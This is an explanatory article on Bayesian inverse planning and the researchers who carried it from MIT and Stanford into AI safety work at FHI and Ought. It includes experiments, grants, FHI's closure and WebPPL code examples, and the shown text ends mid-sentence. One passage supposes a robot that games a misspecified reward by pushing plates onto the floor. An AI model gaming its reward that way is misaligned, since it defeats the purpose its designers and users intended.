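# Researchers who carried computational cognitive science into AI safety organizations

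## Bayesian cognitive science and the problem of inferring what people want

Bayesian cognitive science studies the mind as a system that draws probabilistic inferences from limited data. Researchers build mathematical models of mental abilities, such as learning a word or guessing another person's goal, and compare the models' output with people's judgments. In the 2010s, a few researchers with this training, from laboratories at MIT and Stanford, joined organizations working on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They brought explicit models of how people plan, err and deliberate. Most of that work builds on a method for inferring what people want from what they do.

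### Two laboratories and their method

Josh Tenenbaum's Computational Cognitive Science group at MIT studies how people learn so much from so little. The University of Chicago's page *Josh Tenenbaum* gives the example of a two-year-old who has seen three or four horses and can judge whether almost any new thing is a horse, occasionally mistaking a donkey or a camel for one. Three or four examples fit many possible concepts, so the child must also draw on background knowledge. In a set of project slides, Tenenbaum asked what form this knowledge takes and how it guides inference from sparse data. He proposed probabilistic models built on structured representations such as graphs, grammars and programs. On the page *Josh Tenenbaum* at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, he describes aiming both to understand human learning and to build machines that come closer to it.

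Noah Goodman, who trained as a mathematician, entered cognitive science at MIT in 2005 and moved to Stanford in 2010 to run the Computation and Cognition Lab, according to LawZero's biography *Noah Goodman*. Stanford University's page *Noah D. Goodman* lists his research interests, which include the meaning of language, the acquisition of abstract knowledge, and how people reason about the traits, states and actions of others.

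Both groups rely on generative models, which describe how observed data come about. A researcher can run such a model forward to simulate data, or invert it to infer causes. Psychologists of vision often draw a comparison with computer graphics. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and seeing is the reverse problem of recovering the scene from the image. In social understanding, the forward direction runs from beliefs and desires to behavior.

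To test such a model, the researcher picks a set of situations and uses the inverted model to compute the probability of each possible cause. Volunteers then see the same situations and rate how likely each cause seems. The model's probabilities should rise and fall with the volunteers' ratings, and should do so more closely than those of rival models, at least one of which should be much simpler. A good fit is evidence that people interpret others as if they were using such a model. It doesn't show whether the people being observed actually act as the model assumes.

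### Bayes' rule and noisy choice

Suppose that an office has a coffee machine and a kettle, and that a newcomer wants to know which drink a colleague, Ana, prefers. The probability that the newcomer gives to "Ana prefers coffee" before seeing anything is the prior. The likelihood is the probability that Ana would act as she did if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the newcomer has taken her action into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

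P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," so one computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood contains all the psychology and requires an account of how goals produce actions. The standard account comes from decision theory. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. If coffee has a utility of 1 for Ana and going without has a utility of 0, and she thinks the machine is out of order half the time, then walking to the machine has an expected utility of 0.5, which depends on her beliefs as well as her tastes.

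An agent who always took the action with the highest expected utility would be too rigid for this purpose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimal behavior in this setting is generally deterministic, with one best action in each situation. An observer who took people to be perfect in this sense would have to rule out a goal completely after a single wasted step. Modelers therefore use softmax choice, in which better options are chosen more often without being certain:

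P(a|s) ∝ exp(α·EU(s,a))

Here, s is the situation, a is an action, EU is expected utility, and α sets how strongly expected utility affects the choice. At α = 0, the agent picks at random. With two options of utility 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with probability e^α/(e^α + 1), or 73% at α = 1 and 95% at α = 3. As α grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

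The newcomer can now calculate the probability that Ana prefers coffee. Suppose she values either coffee at 1 and tea at 0 or the reverse, both drinks are available, and the newcomer starts at even odds. Ana goes to the coffee machine. At α = 1, the posterior for coffee is 73%, and it rises to 95% if she makes the same choice on three mornings in total. At α = 3, one morning is enough to reach 95%, because a more consistent agent's choices carry more information. The posterior also depends on the prior. If the newcomer had started with only a 20% chance that Ana preferred coffee, one trip at α = 1 would raise it to about 40%.

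Only the product of α and the utilities enters the formula, so this evidence can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal and chooses sloppily from someone who cares a little and chooses carefully. The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. Economists call the same formula multinomial logit and, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually attribute the apparent randomness to considerations that the chooser can see and the observer can't. Under that interpretation, Ana's occasional cup of tea was right for her that day, whereas treating the noise as error makes it a slip. Both interpretations give the same probabilities but imply different things about what she wanted.

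### The maze experiments

Chris Baker and Rebecca Saxe worked with Tenenbaum on turning this into a theory of how people understand action. Their 2005 paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, set out the framework with a mainly qualitative account of people's inferences. Their 2009 paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested it quantitatively. Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have led a planner to act as the person did. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) contrasts planning, which goes from a goal to a plan, with inverse planning, which goes from a plan to a goal.

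Volunteers watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trail. The grid held three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The cover story was that scientists had filmed members of an intelligent alien species, each heading for some goal. At chosen points the animation stopped, and the volunteers picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were by comparison. The main experiment used 99 of these clips.

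The agent incurred a penalty of 1 for each step, or √2 for a diagonal one, until it reached its goal. A rational agent would take the shortest path, but softmax choice (with α written as β in the paper) allowed for some wandering. Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning. In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there. The changing-goal model gives it a small probability of switching goals at each step, and the subgoal model lets it deliberately pass through an intermediate point. They compared these models with a last-step rule that involves almost no planning, under which the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved toward.

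If the circle goes around the wall even though a gap offers a shortcut to B, then B is unlikely to be its goal, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. Ten steps in, the circle's latest moves fit A and B equally well, yet volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely because they were using the whole path. The last-step rule gave the two goals about equal odds. If the circle then turned toward B, the volunteers switched to B immediately, while the fixed-goal model still favored A because of the earlier detour. The changing-goal model matched the volunteers' judgments at both points.

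In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path first and then judged what goal the alien had had at an earlier point. In a third, participants saw up to four trips by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations between the model and the average human rating, corrected for overfitting, were as follows (1 is a perfect match).

| Task | Volunteers | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last-step rule |
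|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal as the path unfolds | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal in hindsight | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

These numbers are very high for psychology, but the top row should be interpreted cautiously, because a crude rule reached 0.96 there and every model made similar predictions on most clips. The changing-goal model's advantage came almost entirely from the clips in which the path went around or through a gap. The prediction task is better evidence. Volunteers who have seen an alien make the same detour from several starting points expect it to do so again. The subgoal model can reproduce this expectation, but the fixed-goal model and the last-step rule can't. The subgoal model assigns complicated goals a lower prior probability, so under Bayes' rule it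 infers a subgoal only when a detour is large or repeated.

A different model fit best in the third experiment than in the first two, and the best-fitting noise setting changed from 2.0 to 0.5 to 5.0 across the three. Baker and colleagues explained the change of model by noting that the winner in each experiment also best explained the aliens' paths, so a rational observer would have changed models too. All the volunteers came from MIT's subject pool and were told they were watching intelligent beings. The agents in the models always knew the layout of the maze, so the experiments left out false beliefs. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be unusually close to optimal at walking through mazes.

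Some later results challenge inverse planning. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes people watching a robot arm reach for one of two objects along 14 different trajectories, only two of them efficient. The viewers hesitated and made mistakes when a trajectory overlapped with others they were not watching at the time, which algorithms based on rational goal recognition don't explain. The paper conjectures that the early trials had taught viewers to expect inefficient movements. Inverse planning could account for this if observers also learn how an agent tends to move, but memory would then explain some of what the theory attributes to planning.

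The approach still spread. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues, including Goodman and Owain Evans, extended it to scenes in which one agent helps or obstructs another. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind have since come close to how people infer beliefs, preferences, costs and even habits from behavior.

### The same problem in machine learning

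Computer scientists had already approached this problem through reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The setting is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities with which an action leads to the next state, a discount on future rewards, and a reward function that gives the payoff for each state and action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They suggested using it to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimizing. Later definitions tend to drop the word "optimal". Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement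 Learning* (2018), for example, allows any observed behavior.

Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits anything at all. Their remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian route and computed a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge and an expert's actions:

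P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

With "goal" in place of "reward", this is the equation for inverse planning. Baker and colleagues, citing Ng and Russell, offered "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as alternative names. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) likewise treats theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, as equivalent to IRL. The two methods also share the same ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward. They offer a solution for agents whose choices include a controlled amount of randomness, as softmax choices do, because how often such an agent takes the second-best option shows roughly how much worse that option is.

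Psychologists and engineers have different aims. A psychologist scores an inverse planning model against the judgments of human observers, so if people systematically misread an agent, a good model should make the same mistake. An engineer wants the actual reward, or one good enough to train a machine, so reproducing human mistakes doesn't help. Their methods differ accordingly. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) observes that cognitive scientists lean toward Bayesian methods, whereas engineers are more comfortable with methods that scale to large data sets. The maze studies used a few dozen volunteers and models with one or two adjustable parameters. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, which learned the route preferences of Google Maps users, has 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips.

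AI safety researchers became interested in this kind of inference because a machine trained by reinforcement learning pursues whatever reward its designers wrote, and for most tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Chess is easy, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. But Rawat and Rust, citing 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, note that reinforcement learning doesn't specify the right reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A robot rewarded for a bare table may push the plates onto the floor, and a more capable machine will find more ways to score well while defeating the purpose. If the machine could learn what people care about from their behavior, its designers wouldn't have to list everything in advance. It would need to serve those preferences without adopting them. A robot that sees Ana head for the coffee machine every morning should bring her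 coffee, but should not want any itself. It would also need a sound account of how preferences lead to actions. Ana may walk to a coffee machine that broke down overnight, or pour a fourth cup she had resolved to skip, and a robot that assumes she is well informed and roughly rational will count both as things she wants.

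## Who moved from the MIT and Stanford labs into AI safety, and how

Two people clearly moved from these laboratories to AI safety organizations. Owain Evans went from MIT to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford. Andreas Stuhlmüller went from MIT to Goodman's lab at Stanford, then founded Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco. At least two more members of Goodman's lab later worked at AI companies, and more people joined Evans and Stuhlmüller from other fields. Stuhlmüller's doctorate is in cognitive science, but Evans's is in philosophy, and the evidence that he trained in cognitive science comes mostly from papers he wrote as a student.

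### Evans at MIT

According to Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), he studied philosophy and mathematics as an undergraduate at Columbia and began his MIT doctorate in 2008. By the end of 2009 he had coauthored *Help or Hinder*, the paper that extended inverse planning to scenes where one agent helps or obstructs another. All six authors, including Goodman and Tenenbaum, listed MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences as their address. Stuhlmüller was not a coauthor, so the paper is evidence of Evans's early research training but not that the two trained together.

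The scenes in *Help or Hinder* take place in a maze containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. A small agent wants to reach the flower or the tree. A large agent, which can push both the boulder and the small agent around, may want one of these objects for itself, or may want to help or hinder the small one. Ullman and colleagues defined the large agent's reward in the social cases as

R(large) = ρ × E[R(small)] − cost of the action

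where E[R(small)] is the reward that the large agent expects the small one to get. The number ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size sets how much the large agent cares. Suppose the small agent can expect a reward of 1 and a step costs the large agent 1. A helper with ρ = 3 then scores 2 for taking the step, and a hinderer with ρ = −3 scores −4. To work out the expectation, the large agent needs its own model of how the small one plans. An observer who inverts all this is therefore reasoning about a planner who is reasoning about another planner.

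Twenty adults watched 24 such scenarios, each stopped at four points, and chose the large agent's most likely goal at each point. Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as how far each agent was from each object and whether the distance was shrinking. Overall, the two did about equally well, with correlations with the adults' judgments of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was slightly better at recognizing when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, but it was poor at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation was 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to the scenarios without a movable boulder, its correlation on the scenarios with one was only 0.42. This is fairly good evidence that people were using some notion of what the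 agents wanted, although the inverse planning model was also tuned somewhat, with parameter ranges chosen to suit the scenarios.

In one scenario that the model got wrong, the large agent nudged the small one a step toward the flower and then went to the tree. People saw the nudge as help, but the model did not, because the small agent was already so close to the flower that a rational helper would have saved itself the effort. Another limitation is that both agents knew the layout of the maze in every scenario. Ullman and colleagues called this a simplification of a more realistic framework in which agents have partial or false knowledge.

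Evans took up that more realistic case in his thesis. He had earlier written *Learning Structured Preferences* with Leon Bergen and Tenenbaum, again listing an address in Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The paper combined Bayesian inference with economists' models of utility and tested the combination on adult volunteers. From 2013 to 2015 he was a research assistant in MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project. In 2014 he gave introductory talks on Venture, a language for writing probabilistic models as programs, at Oxford, at Cambridge and at a summer school run by DARPA, the US defense research agency.

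The thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), draws about equally on economics, machine learning and cognitive science. Evans begins by discussing how what someone prefers may differ from what they would prefer if they were better informed, and how people want some things only as a means to others. He then builds models that learn the preferences of agents who have false beliefs or whose plans change over time, and he writes those agents as short programs. The last part deals with combinations of goods. Tea and coffee can replace each other, but a printer is worth little without ink, so an observer can't always infer a person's preferences by valuing each item separately.

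MIT's library lists Evans's degree as a doctorate in linguistics, presumably because linguistics and philosophy share a department there. The library record names one adviser, the philosopher Roger White. Evans also lists Vikash Mansinghka, who supervised the machine learning. This training was unusual for a philosopher, and it enabled Evans both to argue about what a preference is and to write code that infers preferences.

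### A philosopher's institute turns to AI

FHI suited that combination because it brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study large questions about humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, and the first grant covered only three years. Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that FHI at first had just three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a central subject after 2010, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

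Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Sandberg says that FHI's members responded partly by participating in AI conferences and publishing there. Evans's work suited this plan because reviewers could judge its equations, working software and experiments without having an opinion about superintelligence. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows that Evans had also attended an FHI seminar on the limits of technological progress in May 2012, three years before he joined the staff.

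Evans arrived as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015. His fellowship was named after Amlin, a reinsurance company that was working with FHI on the risks of insurers all relying on the same catastrophe models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, funded his own project in its first round of AI safety grants that year. According to Sandberg, FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the round. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* lists the award for Evans's project as $227,212. Evans was the principal investigator and lists Stuhlmüller as his partner on the grant, which ran until 2018.

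The proposal is also the clearest statement of why Evans thought the work mattered. Existing algorithms for learning preferences assumed that people plan and act optimally, but people plan routes less well than Google Maps because they can't compare as many paths, and they procrastinate and act on impulse. Evans wanted algorithms that could learn what people value despite this. He promised to test them on real-world data, compare their conclusions with people's own judgments about their preferences, and ask whether such a method could ever teach an AI system the whole of human values. According to a later article from the Future of Life Institute, the research was meant to address the danger that a powerful system could infer the wrong goals from human behavior and cause harm by acting on them.

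Revathi Kumar's progress report on the grant, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), lists two papers, several talks and an unfinished online textbook. Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote the papers with Goodman, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* lists Evans at Oxford and the other two at Stanford. Daniel Hawthorne, a psychologist from Goodman's lab, helped survey hundreds of people online to see whether they drew the same conclusions as the model. So Evans kept working with his old collaborators after he moved to Oxford. The grant paid for work that a cognitive science lab might have done anyway for a different reason.

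The report also mentions a newer project, with Stuhlmüller and the machine learning researcher David Krueger, on predicting the judgment someone would reach after long deliberation from signals that are easier to obtain. This shifted the target from what people choose, mistakes included, to what they would conclude after correcting some of those mistakes. In 2018 Evans and Stuhlmüller won a second grant from the Future of Life Institute, of about $225,000 over three years, for "factored cognition", splitting a hard reasoning task into small parts that can each be done with little context. By then Stuhlmüller had set up Ought to pursue the idea full time. Evans became a research scientist at FHI in 2017 and took a second post at Ought in 2019.

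### Why FHI closed

In the last years before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was no longer short of money. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global catastrophic risks among other causes, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. But FHI had trouble with its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The freeze left much of the larger grant unspent. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

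Accounts agree well on the dates but much less on the reasons. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg describes slow suffocation by bureaucracy, and recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account.

The journalist Tom Ough reported the same complaints in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but he also found people who thought FHI was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former employee, wrote that being uncooperative constantly hurt the institute. Staff ignored rules about email software and risk assessments for travel. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for young researchers, resigned in 2021, he told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.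 The Faculty also wanted articles in respected philosophy journals, but FHI, which had grown larger than the Faculty itself, employed many people who were not philosophers and had no reason to write them.

Oxford has explained little about the closure. In a statement reproduced from a philosophy blog in the post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, the university called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the statement it had already issued, and the Faculty's chair declined to comment. Nearly all the firsthand testimony therefore comes from FHI's side, so it would be unwise to treat the dispute as settled. The freeze probably damaged research more than the closure did. Sandberg says that because of the freeze, FHI lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones well before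 it closed.

FHI's closing statement listed eight key papers on AI safety, and Evans is an author of three of them. In autumn 2025, his website described him as director of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that studies deception, situational awareness and related behavior in language models. He was also an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and was still on Ought's board.

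### Stuhlmüller and Ought

Stuhlmüller had closer ties to the two laboratories. He earned his doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2015 under Goodman and Tenenbaum. In his thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, he used programs that make random choices to represent concepts and to model people reasoning about one another's reasoning. He also developed faster ways to compute what such programs imply. Stanford's Computation and Cognition Lab lists him among its alumni as both a graduate student and a postdoc. Goodman had moved from MIT to Stanford in 2010, so Stuhlmüller probably did part of his MIT doctorate there.

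Stuhlmüller then left academia to start Ought. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought in May 2018, describing it as a new organization with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think." Stuhlmüller expected that people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, and he wanted to work on that use directly. He also thought a concrete picture of how AI might benefit people would be useful because others could criticize and improve it. In his Foresight Institute profile, he says, "I care a lot about whether AI will make us wise enough fast enough." He argues that people's power to act is growing quickly and that their ability to understand and steer it has to keep up.

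A system built on inverse planning infers what people want by watching them go about their day. Ought instead planned to help people work out for themselves what they think, with machines doing a growing share of the reasoning. But both approaches start from an explicit model of how a mind gets from one step to the next, and someone who had spent a doctorate writing thought processes as programs would have found it natural to ask which parts a machine could run.

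In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy explained that it funded Ought partly because it considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected. Amplification, an idea of Paul Christiano's, means using many calls to a weaker AI assistant to help a person answer questions that neither could answer alone. Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was excited by Ought's plan and made a grant of his own alongside. "We trust his judgement," the funder wrote. It also noted some "minor indications" of promise, including an affiliation with Goodman, which it expected to help Ought attract staff and money. Daniel Dewey, who had been one of FHI's first AI safety researchers, investigated the grant.

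The grant was a bet on a person and on an adviser's opinion of him, made before there were results to assess. That is normal for a first grant to a new organization, but it makes the award little evidence of whether the ideas worked. The award does show that the connection with Stanford had practical value. Open Philanthropy didn't expect many academic papers in return and said it would treat any as a bonus. Evans, at FHI, had nearly the opposite incentive, because the institute hoped to win over skeptics with conference papers.

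Two larger grants followed. The table sets them beside the Future of Life Institute awards.

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Evans, with Stuhlmüller | 2015–2018 | $227,212 | Learning human values from imperfect choices |
| Future of Life Institute | Evans, with Stuhlmüller | 2018–2021 | about $225,000 | Factored cognition |
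| Open Philanthropy | Ought | May 2018 | $525,000 | General support for work on deliberation and amplification |
| Open Philanthropy | Ought | November 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | General support for work on factored cognition |
| Open Philanthropy | Ought | January 2020 | $1,593,333 | General support for work on factored cognition |

The last figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy on its grants, lists the same award as $1,333,333, and neither entry explains the difference. Either way, Ought received around $3 million from Open Philanthropy in under two years, several times what the Future of Life Institute gave to the pair's projects over six years. The sums were still small for a research organization. In its 2018 budget, Ought expected to add up to four employees by 2020, including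 a web developer and an operations manager.

Ought gradually became a software maker. By April 2023, *The Reasoning Revolution with Ought's Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller* (2023) described it as a "product-driven research lab" whose main product was Elicit, an AI assistant for searching and summarizing scientific literature. Elicit has since become a separate company. Elicit's *Our team* lists Stuhlmüller as cofounder and chief executive, and he says the company now focuses on the life sciences, where it helps researchers and analysts weigh evidence for high-stakes decisions. Stuhlmüller explains Elicit's purpose in much the same terms he once used for the nonprofit, but of the two researchers who moved, only the other still does AI safety research as such.

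### Others from the labs, and colleagues from elsewhere

Two other members of Goodman's lab could be counted, which would bring the number to four. Long Ouyang was a graduate student and postdoc there. He went to OpenAI and was the first author of its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions using people's rankings of its answers. Michael Henry Tessler was a graduate student in the lab, then a postdoc at MIT, and later joined Google DeepMind. Both went to companies that build AI systems, where research on making models useful is hard to separate from research on making them safe, so whether they moved into AI safety depends on how broadly one defines it.

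Most of their contemporaries did not go into AI safety. Bergen, Evans's coauthor, became a professor of linguistics at the University of California, San Diego, and Judith Degen and Greg Scontras took similar posts at Stanford and Irvine. Justine Kao went to Apple to work on Siri. Hawthorne, who had helped with the survey for one of the preference papers, cofounded a company called Datawall. Graduates of the lab who wanted to leave academia had plenty of options, and AI safety was not an obvious one. It's reasonable to think that Evans and Stuhlmüller moved because of their own convictions and contacts rather than as part of a general movement from cognitive science into the field.

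Goodman stayed at Stanford, but LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, lists him among its people. A contributor biography from April 2025 gives his second job as research engineer at Google DeepMind.

Much of the work people associate with this migration also depended on colleagues from outside the two laboratories, so not all of it can be credited to cognitive science. John Salvatier, a professional software engineer, worked on the code library behind the online textbook, especially its visualizations. Daniel Filan contributed substantially to the book as a research assistant. William Saunders began working with Evans in 2017 and was the first author of papers with both Evans and Stuhlmüller. At Ought, Jungwon Byun, the cofounder who ran operations, had an economics degree and had led growth at the lending company Upstart. Ben Rachbach, who ran experiments there, was a former software engineer,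 according to Ought's team page.

Evans also influenced people beyond those who came with him. His website lists 39 people he has mentored since 2016, most of them on projects with little connection to inverse planning. By autumn 2025, six of them, including Saunders, worked at Anthropic. Filan was a senior research manager at MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and Salvatier was an independent researcher. Krueger, who had worked on the deliberation project, was an assistant professor at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

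### Berkeley

At Berkeley, cognitive scientists could work on the same questions without changing jobs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Tom Griffiths, who then directed Berkeley's Computational Cognitive Science Lab, was one of the center's original investigators and remained a professor of psychology. Russell had helped define inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, so the center already had a strong interest in inferring people's preferences from their behavior. A student who wanted to connect models of human thinking with AI safety could find advisers for both on one campus.

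That arrangement had advantages that Evans and Stuhlmüller lacked. A university department outlives any one project, and its members can return to ordinary psychology if AI safety funding ends. But FHI was also part of a university, and its closure shows that this protection depends on whether the department wants the work. Ought had more freedom to change direction and used it to build a product, which would have been hard for an academic lab.

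Brian Christian's path fits neither pattern. According to his website, he was a research assistant in the Berkeley lab in 2007, became an affiliate of the center in 2020, and began a doctorate at Oxford in 2023. His thesis is titled *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. He became a research fellow at the center in 2026.

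## Agents written as probabilistic programs, and the textbook that taught them

Evans and Stuhlmüller brought a technique from MIT and Stanford for modeling a person as a short computer program. Such a program can simulate how a person plans ahead, acts on beliefs and makes mistakes, and a researcher can work backward from the person's actions to infer what they want. Goodman and his collaborators built the languages that made this practical. Evans and Stuhlmüller then wrote a textbook on the technique for people outside the two laboratories.

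### Why a program can be a theory of a mind

A theory of how Ana chooses her drinks should predict her choice in any situation she might face, including ones in which nobody has watched her. A program can do this by taking what she wants, what she believes and where she is, and returning the probability of each thing she might do next. A researcher can change one input, such as her belief that the coffee machine works, and see how the probabilities change. Writing the program also exposes gaps in the theory, because code with a missing step doesn't run.

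Many older tools for probabilistic modeling require a fixed list of variables, which makes them awkward for modeling minds. A person may plan two steps ahead or twenty, and may think about a friend who is thinking about them. Programs can represent this kind of reasoning with functions that call themselves or one another. Still, a program that predicts a person's choices perfectly may not work the way the person does, because two different programs can give the same output for every input.

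A probabilistic program makes random choices, and a programmer can condition it on observations. An early example in the textbook, with the variables renamed, is about three coins:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var second = flip(0.5);
  var third = flip(0.5);
  condition(first + second + third === 2);
  return first;
}});
```

Each `flip(0.5)` tosses a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The `condition` line discards every run that doesn't have exactly two heads, and `Infer` computes how often each value of `first` occurs in the remaining runs. Three of the eight equally likely outcomes have two heads, and the first coin is heads in two of those three, so the answer is 2/3. The programmer describes only how the coins fall and what someone saw, and the language applies Bayes' rule.

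### From Church to WebPPL

Goodman, Mansinghka, Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced a language of this kind in *Church* (2008). They named it after the logician Alonzo Church and built it on Scheme, a programming language in which functions can take and return other functions. According to *Venture* (2014), which describes the language Evans gave talks about, Church gives up more efficiency for expressiveness than comparable languages do. *Venture* recommends Church for problems that involve reasoning about reasoning, such as planning and theory of mind.

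WebPPL (pronounced "web people") came next. *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2014), an online book, builds the language piece by piece. The book grew out of a class they had taught that year at ESSLLI, a European summer school on logic, language and information, and US military research agencies helped pay for it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller kept much of what made Church useful but based WebPPL on part of JavaScript, which runs in every web browser. A WebPPL program normally can't change a variable's value or use an ordinary loop, so it repeats steps through functions that call themselves. These restrictions take some getting used to, but they make it easier for the system to pause a program at a random choice and explore each way the program could continue.

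### A textbook that readers could run

Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan published *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* online in 2016 and revised parts of it until 2019. They assumed readers had some programming experience but explained nearly everything else. FHI announced the book as a way to teach people to build richer models of human planning, including its biases and limits. Evans's grant from the Future of Life Institute and another from Alexander Tamas paid for it. The announcement ended by advertising internships in AI safety and reinforcement learning, so FHI evidently hoped to recruit some readers.

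Evans and his coauthors distinguish two uses for a model of an agent. One is to solve a practical decision problem, where the best agent makes the best decisions. The other is to learn what people want from what they do, which requires an agent that makes the same mistakes as people. Their textbook begins with agents that plan well, inverts them to infer preferences, adds biases and mental limits, and then turns to several agents reasoning about one another. They never finished it, and at least two planned chapters on inference methods are only stubs.

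Readers can edit and run every piece of code in the book without installing anything, and the exercises depend on this. In one, Bob is walking through a small grid of streets toward a restaurant, and the reader has to find different ways to change his preferences so that he ends up at the southern branch of a donut chain. The reader could make donuts more attractive, make the other restaurants worse, or make walking so unpleasant that Bob settles for the nearest food. Trying all three shows the reader why behavior doesn't determine a reward function, a problem that Ng and Russell raised in 2000.

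### A single choice

The book's first agent, Tom, must choose between an Italian restaurant and a French one, and he cares only about eating pizza. The obvious program looks up what each choice would lead to and returns the better one. Evans and his coauthors then reach the same answer with a less obvious program, which picks a restaurant at random, conditions on Tom having eaten pizza, and infers which restaurant he picked. Only the Italian restaurant serves pizza, so the program returns that one. Researchers call this planning as inference, and it lets programs make decisions with the same methods they use to draw conclusions from evidence.

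Conditioning on the best outcome fails once luck is involved. Suppose that Tom now cares about the quality of his meal, which is worth −10 to him if bad, 6 if good and 8 if spectacular. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the French one with probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. If Tom conditioned on a spectacular meal, he would choose the Italian restaurant 80% of the time, even though its expected utility is only 3.2 and the French restaurant's is 5.3. The fix is to replace `condition` with something gentler:

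```
var tom = function() {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(restaurants);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action));
    return action;
  }});
};
```

`uniformDraw` draws a restaurant at random. The `factor` line keeps every run but multiplies its weight by e to the power of the number in parentheses, so better restaurants count for more. `Infer` then converts the weights into probabilities. The result is softmax choice, and at α = 1 Tom picks the French restaurant 89% of the time.

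Evans and his coauthors defend this rule mainly as a simple and mathematically convenient model of imperfect choice, with some support from experiments. Its probabilities also change smoothly with the utilities, which some methods for inferring utilities rely on.

### A planner that predicts itself

In most real problems, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterward. Evans and his coauthors compare this to a game in which the other player is one's future self. They define the expected utility of taking action a in state s as

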